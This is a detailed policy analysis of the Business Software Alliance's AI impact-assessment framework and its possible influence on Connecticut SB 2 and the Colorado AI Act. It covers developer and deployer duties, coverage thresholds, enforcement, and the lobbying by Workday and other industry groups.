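# BSA's role in Connecticut SB 2 and the Colorado AI Act

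## BSA, its impact-assessment proposal and the two state bills

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is the global trade association of companies that make software for other businesses. In 2024, when it was called "BSA | The Software Alliance", it took part in the debate over two of the first American bills on discrimination by private companies' AI systems. That May, Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 (SB 2) failed and Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, became law. By then, BSA had been asking governments for nearly three years to make companies assess the risks of such systems. It is harder to establish whether BSA caused the bills to resemble its proposal than whether they resembled it at all. Both questions depend on what BSA proposed and what its members had at stake.

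### The association and its members

BSA's members include Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Workday, which sells software for managing staff. The membership grew as AI became a bigger political issue. Aaron Cooper, BSA's vice president for global policy, listed 24 members in October 2021, in testimony attached to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*. Two years later, BSA's chief executive listed 39 in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (Espinel, 2023). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, joined on 3 July 2024 (BSA, 2024), after the two legislatures had voted on the 2024 bills. By January 2026 it was prominent enough in the association that MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* (2026) named only OpenAI and Microsoft as examples of members.

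Most of these companies make their money selling tools to the employers, banks and landlords that decide who gets a job, loan or apartment. The effect of an AI discrimination law on them therefore depends largely on how it divides duties between seller and customer. Giving the seller too many duties makes it answer for uses it cannot see, but giving the customer too many may discourage the customer from buying.

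### The basic terms

An employer that buys résumé-screening software illustrates most of the vocabulary. The software company is the *developer* because it built or substantially modified the system. The employer is the *deployer* because it uses the system on applicants. Hiring is a *consequential decision*, meaning one that materially affects a person's access to things like a job, loan, home, insurance, schooling or health care. The software may count as a *high-risk AI system* because of its part in that decision, but people disagree about how large that part must be before a law applies.

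*Algorithmic discrimination* occurs when the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful differential impact on it, whether or not anyone intends it. *AI is already screening job resumes and rental apartment applications* (Bedayn, Associated Press, 2024) describes a hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned. The algorithm had learned from past résumés, mostly from men. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" or listed a women's college, even though it had no information about applicants' gender.

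There are several ways to look for such a problem. An *impact assessment* is a company's own written review of a system's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards. An *independent audit* is a test or review by an outside party. The employer could complete an impact assessment every year without any outsider testing the software. A *risk management program* consists of the policies, processes and staff that a company maintains to find and reduce AI risks.

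### *Confronting Bias*

BSA published *Confronting Bias* in June 2021 after working on it for a year with member companies. *Confronting Bias* explains, step by step, how a company should carry out an impact assessment. It defines AI bias as the behavior of systems that "systematically and unjustifiably yield less favorable, unfair, or harmful outcomes" for particular demographic groups. This definition is broader than algorithmic discrimination in the legal sense because an outcome can be unjustified without being unlawful.

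The framework covers a system's design, development and deployment, on the grounds that bias can enter at any stage and a single check before launch will miss some of it.

At the start of design, the company chooses what the system will predict. It writes down the problem the system will solve, who will use it and where, how someone might misuse it, and which groups it could harm. BSA warns of a hospital system that used patients' past healthcare costs as a stand-in for their healthcare needs. Because minority patients had historically had less access to care and so had cost less, the system put healthier white patients ahead of them. A résumé screener that uses past promotions as the measure of a good hire could fail in much the same way.

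At this stage the company also chooses one or more measures of fairness to test the system against later, and records why it chose them. It has to choose because no system can satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once. BSA cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's count of at least 21 such definitions.

The assessment next records where the data came from, who labeled them and how, and whether the people in them resemble those the deployer will use the system on. It also includes a check for past prejudice in the data. BSA describes a British medical school that trained an admissions system on its own past decisions. Those decisions had disfavored women and racial minorities with equal credentials, and the system did the same.

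During development, the company examines the model's inputs. Removing race or gender from the data is not enough, because other variables can act as proxies for them. BSA would allow a variable that correlates with a protected trait only if it has a strong logical connection to what the system predicts. A lender could use income, which correlates with gender, because it bears on whether a borrower can repay a loan. It could not use shoe size, which also correlates with gender but has no logical connection to repayment. The company then tests the model's accuracy and error rates across demographic groups, using the measures it chose at the design stage, and documents any changes it makes in response.

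For deployment, the company names who is responsible for the system's outputs. It plans for failure by setting out what would count as a failure, who would notice it, and whether staff could safely switch the system off. It also explains how it will detect "drift", a growing mismatch between the data the model was trained on and the data it now receives. For the employer, drift might come from a change in who applies.

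BSA's framework sets no standard that a system must meet to pass. If a company leaves a risk in place, the framework calls for it to document why it considered the risk acceptable. The assessment is a record of the company's own judgment, and its value depends on who else can read it. BSA would have the company share high-risk assessments with its senior leadership and leaves public disclosure to the developer's discretion. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bedayn it was still unclear how well the impact assessments in the 2024 state bills would catch bias. He also said that without more access to the reports, people would struggle to learn whether an AI had discriminated against them.

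Some of BSA's recommendations go beyond paperwork. It advises against using inscrutable models where both the risk and the potential impact of bias are high. It also says that people subject to consequential decisions should have a way to appeal, which is a real protection. Bedayn reports that Mary Louis, a Black woman, had no such option when a screening service turned down her application for a Massachusetts apartment. She sent references showing 16 years of rent paid early or on time and was told that the service did not accept appeals.

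#### Governance

BSA expects a company to be organized so that it can act on an assessment. The company sets objectives and benchmarks in formal policies, which it reviews periodically. Senior management approves the policies and makes the "go/no-go" decision on high-risk systems. BSA suggests splitting the work among the engineers who build the product, a compliance team that oversees the assessments, and a governance team ideally led by senior managers. It also suggests a clear route for taking problems to executives.

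The framework emphasizes independence, but mostly means independence within the company. People who did not build the system should review its test results, but they can be colleagues of those who did. Outside experts are used where the company's staff lack the necessary expertise or diversity. The standard procedure does not include an independent audit in the sense used above.

#### Who does what

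BSA divides responsibility between developer and deployer according to how the customer gets the model. If the vendor sells every employer the same finished résumé screener, the vendor is responsible for most of the model's risk management. If employers can retrain the screener on their own hiring records, vendor and employer share the responsibility. If the vendor builds a custom model from one employer's data, they still share it, but the employer has most of it.

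The practical argument for this is that a developer can describe its training data but usually can't see what happens after the sale, as Espinel later told the Senate, while the deployer knows how its staff use the system and what complaints come in. Cooper added in House testimony that some customers, for privacy or other reasons, do not let the developer see the data they use for retraining. The arrangement also suits companies that sell customizable software, since it moves responsibility toward the customer as the customer's own data enter the model. The vendor of a standard product keeps most of the work, though, and in every case BSA wants developers to give deployers enough documentation to carry out their own assessments.

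### From best practice to legislation

The framework was not binding, but on the day of its release BSA (2021) called on governments to pass laws requiring private companies to perform impact assessments on high-risk uses of AI. Cooper presented the method to a House task force that October. Espinel made the fullest version of the request for legislation in September 2023, when she told a Senate subcommittee that best-practice documents "are not enough, and legislation is needed".

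She asked Congress to require companies to establish risk management programs, conduct annual impact assessments for high-risk uses, and certify publicly that they had done both. She suggested the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as one way to build such a program. She also argued that lawmakers would be extending a familiar tool, since privacy laws in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia already required impact assessments for some uses of personal data.

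Espinel's description of high-risk AI was narrower than the one in BSA's 2021 framework. The framework recommended assessments where a system "will be used in decision-making processes" with consequential effects on people, and warned that a human in the loop does not make a system free of risk. Espinel spoke of systems that "determine an individual's eligibility" for housing, employment, credit, education, health care, insurance or access to public accommodations. A résumé screener that ranks applicants for a human recruiter clearly falls under the 2021 wording, but it is debatable whether it "determines" anyone's eligibility.

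BSA repeated the request in its 2024 agenda, which asked Congress to require impact assessments of high-risk AI. Axios, which first obtained the agenda, thought federal action was unlikely that year and expected the states and the White House to keep leading.

### Why a trade association would ask for rules

Craig Albright, BSA's senior vice president for US government relations, told Bedayn in March 2024 that once the law catches up with the technology, companies "understand what their responsibilities are" and consumers can trust the technology more. Espinel had already said that businesses will adopt only the AI products they trust. BSA's members sell AI products, so they have a commercial interest in that trust.

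Two further reasons seem plausible, though BSA does not offer them. Cooper's testimony cited responsible-AI work already under way at Adobe, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, so a law built around internal assessments would require the larger members to do work they had partly begun. It would also require less than the main alternative, mandatory bias audits with public results. Bedayn reported that such audits would detect discrimination more accurately, and that industry opposed them, arguing that they would expose trade secrets. He attributed that objection to the industry at large, not to BSA in particular.

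In BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026), Albright wrote that the association had long advocated national technology laws and that a patchwork of state rules served neither companies nor consumers. He proposed that when Congress regulates a specific AI issue, its law should override state laws on that issue. In a July 2026 letter, BSA (2026) urged the Senate Commerce Committee to adopt a single national AI standard. BSA's published summary of the letter lists transparency requirements, content provenance standards and safeguards for frontier models. The summary does not mention impact assessments, but it is short and may leave things out.

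In 2024 there was no national law, and legislators in at least seven states were working on AI discrimination bills. A vendor that sold the same product across the country had good reason to want those bills to be similar.

### What happened to the bills

Connecticut had already adopted impact assessments for its own agencies in 2023, when the General Assembly passed SB 1103, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy*. State Senator James Maroney, a Milford Democrat, wrote the law. Starting in February 2024, it barred state agencies from putting an AI system into use without first assessing its impact. It imposed no such duty on private companies, but it created a working group to recommend rules. SB 2 followed in the next session.

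- 24 April 2024: The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 by 24 votes to 12, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024).
- 8 May 2024: SB 2 died when Connecticut's session ended without a House vote. Governor Ned Lamont had threatened a veto, as CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) reported. The Colorado House passed SB 24-205 the same day.
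- 17 May 2024: Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives 1 February 2026 as the date from which developers would owe a duty of reasonable care, that is, a duty to take reasonable steps against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.
- 2025: The Connecticut Senate passed a second AI bill, which also failed in the House under a veto threat, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). Colorado postponed its law to 30 June 2026.
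- 14 May 2026: Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the Colorado AI Act before it had taken effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* gives the new law's effective date as 1 January 2027.
- 29 May 2026: Lamont signed a different Connecticut bill, SB 5. Its rules on AI in employment decisions require disclosure but no risk assessments, as Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) explain.

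## How the two bills matched BSA's proposal and where they departed from it

The version of SB 2 that the Connecticut Senate passed and the Colorado AI Act as Polis signed it shared most of their structure and much of their wording. Both required companies to run risk management programs and complete impact assessments, as Espinel had asked Congress to require. Both also imposed duties that her request to Congress did not include.

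On 16 September 2024, BSA presented its opinion of the Colorado act to the state task force studying the new law. BSA's slides, *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), list five features BSA "appreciates" and several points on which it recommended "additional clarification".

| Part of the law | SB 2 (Senate version) | Colorado AI Act | BSA on the Colorado act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on high-risk uses | Yes | Yes | Approved, but wanted the definition clarified |
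| Separate developer and deployer duties | Yes | Yes | Approved, but wanted the roles clarified |
| Impact assessments | Deployers | Deployers | Approved |
| Risk management programs | Deployers | Deployers | Approved |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Approved |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Uncertain | Developers and deployers | Wanted clarification |
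| Notice, correction and appeal | Yes | Yes | Wanted clarification |

"Clarification" can mean anything from a drafting fix to a deletion, so the table gives only a rough idea of how satisfied BSA was.

### What makes a system high-risk

Under both bills, an AI system is high-risk if, once in use, it either makes a consequential decision itself or is a "substantial factor" in one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* defines a *substantial factor* as an AI output that helps make the decision and can change its outcome. Rice's (2024) *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* gives nearly the same definition for SB 2. The output doesn't have to change the result in any particular case, so a résumé screener that ranks applicants for a human recruiter would qualify even if the recruiter sometimes overrules it.

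Espinel's narrower test, whether a system "determines" eligibility, left it unclear whether that case was covered. The bills also cover decisions about the "cost or terms" of a service, so software that sets the size of a tenant's deposit could be covered even if the landlord turns nobody away.

Colorado's list of consequential decisions covers education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. SB 2 added criminal justice, including sentencing and parole.

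State lawmakers found it hardest to settle how much an AI output must matter to a decision for the law to apply, according to *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that worked with legislators on such bills. The report places "substantial factor" between "facilitating" a decision, which covers the most systems, and being its "controlling factor", the test in earlier drafts of SB 2. Industry found the compromise unclear, and civil society groups thought it protected too few people.

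Colorado's act lists exclusions meant to reassure the makers of ordinary software, but the list excludes almost nothing. It covers calculators, spreadsheets, databases and other familiar tools only if they neither make a consequential decision nor are a substantial factor in one, and a system that does neither already isn't high-risk. A separate exception for systems that perform "a narrow procedural task" has more effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research and advocacy group, objected to the same exception in Connecticut's 2025 bill. In its *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025), EPIC warned that a company might exempt itself by calling résumé screening a narrow procedural task.

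### What developers owed

The Colorado act requires a developer to give deployers the information they need for their own assessments, including the system's purpose, its foreseeable uses and known misuses, a high-level summary of its training data, and its known limitations. The developer must also explain how it tested the system, what it did about possible bias, and how a person should monitor the system in use. It can supply much of this through "model cards", standard summaries of a model's properties. SB 2 had similar documentation requirements. Both bills also required the developer to publicly describe its high-risk systems and how it manages their discrimination risks.

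This part is close to what BSA wanted. Its 2021 framework also relied on developers to document their systems for customers who could not see how the systems were built.

The boundary between developer and deployer caused more trouble. In Colorado, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it does once deployed, so the maker of a general-purpose tool could become the developer of a high-risk system because a customer used the tool to sort job applicants. BSA warned in its slides that the act might cover many companies whose products are not high-risk. The act limits this problem somewhat by restricting a developer's duty of reasonable care to risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system.

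A customer can also become a developer by deliberately changing an AI system in a way that creates any new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. An employer might do this by retraining a screening tool on its own hiring records. The act exempts changes that result from learning after deployment, but only if the deployer planned for them in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation covers them. BSA also wanted a clearer definition of substantial modification.

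Both bills placed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers, although Espinel had not asked Congress for one. They softened it with a *rebuttable presumption*, under which a court would assume that a company had used reasonable care if it had met the law's other requirements, unless the attorney general showed otherwise. In practice, this would have brought the duty much closer to BSA's model, because a company could largely protect itself by doing the required documentation well.

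### What deployers owed

Colorado's act requires a deployer to have a risk management program that sets out the principles, processes and staff it uses to find, document and reduce discrimination risks, and to review and update the program regularly over the system's life. The program must be reasonable given the deployer's size, the systems it uses, the sensitivity and volume of its data, and a recognized standard. The act names the federal AI Risk Management Framework, which Espinel had recommended, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. It leaves out BSA's advice that senior management approve the policies and decide whether a high-risk system goes ahead.

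An impact assessment under the Colorado act must contain seven things, as far as the deployer reasonably knows them:

1. the system's purpose, intended uses, deployment context and benefits;
2. any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce them;
3. the categories of data the system takes in, and the outputs it produces;
4. the categories of data the deployer used to customize it, if any;
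5. any metrics used to evaluate its performance and known limitations;
6. any transparency measures, including telling consumers that the system is in use;
7. monitoring and user safeguards after deployment.

The deployer must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days after a substantial modification becomes available. An assessment after a modification must also state how closely the deployer's use of the system matched the developer's intentions. One assessment can cover several comparable systems, and an assessment written for another law is acceptable if it is reasonably similar in scope and effect. The deployer must keep the records for at least three years after it stops using the system.

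SB 2 had much the same contents, an annual assessment, and another after each substantial modification.

These requirements are less specific than BSA's own framework. None of the seven items specifically requires the fairness measures, proxy checks or group-by-group error rates in BSA's method. The fifth requires only "any metrics used". Colorado separately requires a yearly review to ensure that each system "is not causing algorithmic discrimination", but the act gives no method for it. The act also gave the attorney general power to write rules on the assessments, which could have filled some of these gaps.

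The bills also gave less responsibility to software sellers than BSA's framework did. Both required only deployers to run the program and complete the assessment, whereas BSA had given the vendor of a standard product most of the responsibility for managing the model's risks. A BSA member that used such a system on its own job applicants would still have been a deployer.

Colorado exempts deployers from the program and the assessment if they have fewer than 50 full-time employees, do not train the system on their own data, and use it as the developer intended. They must also show consumers any comparable assessment the developer has given them. A consumer might therefore get to read the assessment of a small landlord's software, but has no right to see a large landlord's assessment.

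SB 2 had a similar exemption. The Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA) wrote in *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) that the exemption would have freed eligible employers from all reporting and notification requirements. But CBIA doubted that many would be eligible, because hiring software has to be tuned with the employer's own data. Rice reads the exemption more narrowly. In that reading, small deployers would still have had a duty of care and a duty to notify consumers.

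### What consumers gained

Under the Colorado act, a deployer must tell people before the decision that it is using a high-risk system, and explain in plain language what the system is for. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must give the principal reasons, including how and how much the AI contributed and the type and source of the data it used. The person can correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision. A human must review the appeal if that is technically feasible. The deployer can refuse an appeal that is not in the person's best interest, for example where delay might endanger life.

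SB 2 gave people similar rights. A law like this would have helped someone like Mary Louis, whom a tenant-screening service turned down with no way to appeal. BSA had recommended a route of appeal in 2021, so the bills partly matched its proposal here too. In its slides, however, BSA left consumer rights off the list of features it appreciated and asked for clarification of those rights, including how they fit with existing privacy rights.

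### Enforcement and reports of discrimination

Only the attorney general could enforce either bill. SB 2 gave companies 60 days to fix an alleged violation, an allowance that would have ended on 30 June 2026. The Colorado act has no such period, but it gives a defense to a company that finds and fixes a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise follows a recognized risk management framework.

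Neither bill created a private right of action, but the Colorado act left existing legal claims intact, so a rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. The act's presumption of reasonable care applies only when the attorney general sues under the act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* explains that Connecticut's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities would have kept its existing power to act against discrimination.

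The requirement to report discrimination was the clearest departure from BSA's wishes. Under the Colorado act, a developer must notify the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days after its testing shows that a deployed system has caused algorithmic discrimination, or is reasonably likely to have done so. A credible report from a deployer triggers the same duty. A deployer that discovers its system has caused discrimination must notify the attorney general within 90 days.

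In its slides, BSA questions the threshold for reporting and objects that the rule "assumes ongoing relationship between companies". A vendor may have no contact with a customer after the sale. BSA was probably also worried about investigations. JD Supra's *Colorado Legislature Approves AI Bill* notes that a report could increase the risk of an investigation and lead the attorney general to request a company's other documents. BSA deleted the developer's duty to report in the redline it gave Colorado that December, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024).

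SB 2's final requirements are less clear. A week before the vote, the Senate narrowed the duty from cases with a "reasonable likelihood" of discrimination to cases where a company discovered actual discrimination, according to CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024). Rice's summary of the version that passed mentions only documents the attorney general requests.

### Whether the resemblance shows influence

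SB 2 also contained all five features that BSA approved of in Colorado's act, but the two bills were not drafted independently. Colorado's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, worked closely with Maroney on the drafting, and EPIC's *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) describes the Colorado bill as closely mirroring Connecticut's. The two bills' resemblance to BSA's proposal is therefore closer to one piece of evidence of BSA's influence than two.

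The central idea was also widely available. State privacy laws already required assessments, as Espinel had pointed out, and Connecticut had adopted them for its own agencies in 2023. California's AB 331, also from 2023, would have required private companies to assess automated decision tools. It did not pass, but Rice and colleagues report that other states' proposals drew on it. BSA had published its framework two years before AB 331, so its ideas might have reached other states through California, but comparing the texts can't show whether they did.

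Some of the wording is easier to trace. Rice and colleagues link the usual definition of AI to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the phrase "similarly significant" effects to European privacy law. The exceptions to algorithmic discrimination for self-testing, widening an applicant pool and private clubs match those in a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights organization. EPIC thinks the "narrow procedural task" exception came from the EU's AI Act. Legislators seem to have assembled much of the text from existing material.

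The Colorado act lacks BSA's more distinctive proposals, which are a better test of copying. It has no public certification that a company has completed its program and assessments, and it does not vary the division of responsibility according to how a customer obtained the model. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely, but BSA could still have influenced the general design or helped to keep out provisions it disliked.

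### Self-assessment, audits and lawsuits

The main criticism of both bills was that they left companies to check their own AI systems. *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies would not routinely send their assessments to the government, and that no agency or independent organization would test the systems for bias. Labor unions and academics feared discrimination would go undetected until it had done harm. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation that opposed the state's bill, said the bill would give large companies "an extra boot to push down on a worker or consumer".

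The reporting duty supports the criticism. A company must report discrimination that it discovers, so a company that tests carefully has more to report than one that barely tests. The duty of reasonable care and the yearly review encourage careful testing, but an outsider would struggle to tell a thorough review from a superficial one.

Industry responded partly that impact assessments are an established tool in privacy law, while audits lack agreed standards. Rice and colleagues support the point about standards. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, but critics say its statistics may be unreliable and diverge from the "four-fifths" rule in civil rights law. Under that rule, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. For example, if a screener passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every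 100 women, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, which is below the threshold.

New York's experience with mandatory audits does not clearly favor either side. Researchers who checked 391 employers found that only 18 had posted audit reports. They partly blamed definitions that let employers decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. A company has similar discretion in deciding whether its software is a "substantial factor".

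Rice and colleagues also argue that an audit alone usually can't establish how risky a system is, and needs an assessment alongside it. That is a good reason not to replace assessments with audits, but it gives little support for requiring assessments alone.

Companies also worried that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The Colorado act largely addressed this concern by letting companies withhold trade secrets from consumers and business partners, and by keeping documents that the attorney general obtains on request out of public records. The concern is a stronger objection to audits with public results than to a confidential audit for the attorney general, which neither bill required.

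Workday, a BSA member, endorsed California's 2024 bill after legislators removed a provision that would have let citizens sue. It argued that judges, many of whom lack technical expertise, would produce inconsistent rules. Sorelle Friedler, a Haverford College professor who studies AI bias, replied that Americans generally assert their rights by suing. On Connecticut's 2025 bill, EPIC argued that attorneys general have few resources, so companies may gamble that nobody will catch them. It also criticized the presumption of reasonable care, which other discrimination laws do not offer.

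Workday's concern about consistency is reasonable, but when only one office can enforce the law, enforcement depends on that office's budget and priorities. The right to sue under older discrimination laws only partly makes up for this, because an applicant needs evidence to bring such a case, and the most useful document may be the employer's own impact assessment. Litigation could make that assessment public, which the California Chamber of Commerce feared when it opposed that state's bill.

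## Who shaped Connecticut SB 2, and why it did not become law

The best-documented company contribution to SB 2 came from Workday, a BSA member. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported that Workday had shared a confidential model bill with state lawmakers, and that key language in Connecticut's bill matched it almost word for word. Maroney told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill.

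### The working group and Workday's model bill

Workday also reached legislators through a multi-state group that Maroney led. He had earlier brought together lawmakers from many states to make their privacy laws more consistent, and was now doing the same for AI. This group was separate from the Connecticut working group that his 2023 law had created. Bedayn and colleagues describe a bipartisan effort that included lawmakers from Alaska, Colorado, Georgia, Texas and Virginia.

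Through the group, a company that sells the same software everywhere could reach many legislatures at once. A Workday executive told the group about the company's approach on 1 March 2024, the day after SB 2's committee hearing. Other industry groups also had access. Bethany Abbate addressed the group in January 2025 on behalf of the Software & Information Industry Association, another trade group (*Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, 2025).

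The Record found close matches to Workday's language in bills from California, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington, all introduced in January or February 2024. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. If so, legislators there may have copied the wording from colleagues elsewhere, so a textual match alone doesn't show that Workday lobbied for a bill. The case for Workday's influence is stronger in Connecticut because Maroney confirmed that he had received and considered the model.

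Workday's model is much weaker evidence of BSA's influence. It resembled BSA's approach in using impact assessments instead of independent audits, and it gave workers no right to sue. But The Record's account doesn't connect BSA to the draft. Workday says it has been helping to lay the groundwork for AI regulation since 2019, two years before BSA published its framework, so BSA may have gotten the ideas from Workday, which is a member. The two may also have coordinated, or simply had the same commercial interests.

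### The "controlling factor" clause

The most disputed language limited the bill to AI systems that made a consequential decision themselves or were a *controlling factor* in one. The committee bill of 21 February, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), used this test in two definitions. A high-risk AI system was one that met the test "when deployed". An "automated decision tool" was one that a company had "specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified" to meet it, wording close to Workday's. The bill defined algorithmic discrimination in terms of automated decision tools, so a system that an employer used for a purpose its maker had never advertised might be high-risk and still fall outside the definition of discrimination.

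If an AI screening tool ranks job applicants and a recruiter makes the final choice, the employer could argue that the recruiter controlled the decision. If that were right, the employer would not have to complete an impact assessment, maintain a risk management program or notify applicants.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, called the clause "a loophole that swallows the entire law". In *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2*, Scherer (2024) explained that vendors almost always describe such tools as aids to human judgment, and that employers always say a human makes the final decision. A vendor could put a disclaimer in its marketing, and an employer could have someone approve the results without reviewing them. A company that considered itself exempt would not have to disclose that it used the tool, so applicants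 and regulators might never learn that there was anything to challenge.

Scherer also argued that the clause set a lower standard for software than for people. Civil rights laws generally apply when an unlawful consideration influenced a decision, even if it did not control the outcome, because otherwise plaintiffs could almost never prove their case.

Workday responded that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which "an informed human is in the loop" and remains accountable. A recruiter who reads every application can indeed catch mistakes that an automated system would miss. But the clause left companies to judge whether their own recruiters were doing this, and BSA itself had warned in its 2021 framework that human involvement does not make a system free of risk. Workday also had a direct interest in how the law treated hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black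 man over 40, was suing the company, alleging that he had been turned down for more than 100 jobs after applying through its system. Workday said the suit had no merit.

Scherer wanted the bill to cover any system that "makes, or assists in making" a consequential decision. That would have closed the loophole, but it could also have covered software with only a trivial role, such as a program that sorts applications by date.

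### How the text moved

The test changed several times over the next two years, and the requirement for impact assessments eventually disappeared.

| Version | Systems covered | Impact assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Committee bill, February 2024 | Make a decision or are a controlling factor when deployed | Yes |
| Committee substitute, March 2024 | Developed and marketed, or substantially modified, to make a decision or be a controlling factor | Yes |
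| Senate version, April 2024 | Make a decision or are a substantial factor when deployed | Yes |
| Committee version, April 2025 | Intended to make a decision or be a substantial factor, with an exception for human involvement | Yes |
| Senate version, May 2025 | Make a decision or are a substantial factor when deployed | No |
| SB 5, 2026 | Are a substantial factor in employment decisions, or materially influence them | No |

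The first change moved the bill toward Workday's position. In March 2024 the committee approved a substitute, also titled *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024), that combined the two definitions. Scherer had also asked for a single definition, but without the controlling-factor test. The committee kept that test and extended the "developed and marketed" condition to every high-risk system. The bill's rules for high-risk systems would probably not have covered an employer that used an ordinary chatbot to rank résumés, or the chatbot's maker.

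The Senate then broadened the bill. After the Senate amended it on 17 April, CBIA still described the test as "controlling factor". The version the Senate passed a week later used "substantial factor" and dropped the condition about marketing. These changes meant the bill again covered the résumé screener, even if a recruiter made the final choice.

The February and March texts required companies to tell people they were using AI, but not to give an explanation afterwards. Scherer had asked for an explanation and a chance to correct the data. The Senate version added both, along with an appeal. It did not adopt his proposals for independent assessors or for a ban on deploying a system until the company had dealt with any discrimination risk it found.

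Workday's model therefore influenced the early definitions more than the final ones, although the bill still relied on companies' own assessments and on enforcement by the attorney general. The drafts do not show who persuaded the Senate to change the test.

### BSA's two statements

BSA's public comments became more favorable as the bill developed. On 22 February, BSA (2024) thanked Maroney for introducing SB 2 but wanted to continue "refining the scope" and clarifying what developers and deployers had to do. The headline, "BSA Will Continue Work to Shape Connecticut AI Bill", suggests that BSA was already involved.

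A few days later, Albright made a more specific objection in *BSA Voices Support and Offers Feedback to CT AI Bill* (Culhane, 2024), distinguishing access to a benefit from eligibility for it. He said a program that schedules doctors' appointments might affect a patient's access to health care but has nothing to do with whether the patient is eligible for it.

The committee's February and March texts both covered decisions that significantly affected a person's "access to" a service, or its availability, cost or terms. The Senate version replaced "access to" and availability with "provision or denial", but kept cost and terms. That change would probably have helped makers of ordinary appointment schedulers. It is the closest match between a public BSA complaint and a later change to SB 2, though other groups may have raised the same problem. The Senate did not adopt the narrower test of eligibility.

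On 24 April, the day the Senate voted, BSA (2024) said the bill took a "generally workable approach". It praised the bill's focus on high-risk uses and its requirements for impact assessments and risk management programs, and welcomed Maroney's efforts to make state laws consistent. But it said it would keep assessing how the latest version affected enterprise software companies, and it did not ask the legislature to pass the bill.

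Other parts of the industry wanted no bill. The Consumer Technology Association bought advertisements and built a website urging lawmakers to defeat it. When Bedayn and colleagues reported on articles accusing Maroney and Representative Giovanni Capriglione of Texas of promoting "industry-written bills", Maroney pointed to that campaign and said he had worked with people from industry, academia and civil society.

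The campaign is good evidence that the industry was divided, but it doesn't rule out that Workday helped write the bill, since other companies could still have opposed it. BSA and Workday were prepared to accept a law built around internal assessments, while the Consumer Technology Association was trying to stop it.

### Lamont and the House

SB 2 reached the House calendar on 25 April 2024, according to FastDemocracy, and got no further. The main obstacle was Governor Lamont's veto threat.

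Governor Lamont's office and many employers feared that AI companies would avoid Connecticut if neighboring states had no similar rules. CBIA reported that business and economic development leaders wanted the rules to take effect only once enough surrounding states had adopted something similar, but SB 2 had no such condition. BSA's approval of the bill's general approach did little to ease this concern. Colorado's passage of a similar bill did not remove it either, because Lamont was worried about being first in the region.

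He also argued that discrimination laws already applied to AI. They do, but an applicant who does not know that software rejected her may have trouble using them. The notice requirements in SB 2 were partly meant to solve that problem.

### The 2025 bill

Maroney tried again in 2025 with a longer bill. It kept the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, and added a third kind of company, the *integrator*. OLR (2025), an analysis by the legislature's Office of Legislative Research, defines an integrator as a business that builds someone else's high-risk AI system into its own product without developing or substantially modifying the system. One example is a payroll company that adds another firm's résumé screener to its software. The integrator would need a contract with the developer and could take over some of the developer's documentation duties.

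The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) summarizes BSA's testimony at the hearing on 26 February, where it asked for amendments. BSA supported impact assessments, risk management programs and enforcement by the attorney general alone. It suggested changes to the terms used for high-risk AI and to the duties of different companies in the supply chain. It also wanted any rules for general-purpose AI to follow the EU's AI Act. The summary does not record whether BSA supported the integrator category. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, which opposed the bill, found the term "integrator" confusing and wanted it removed.

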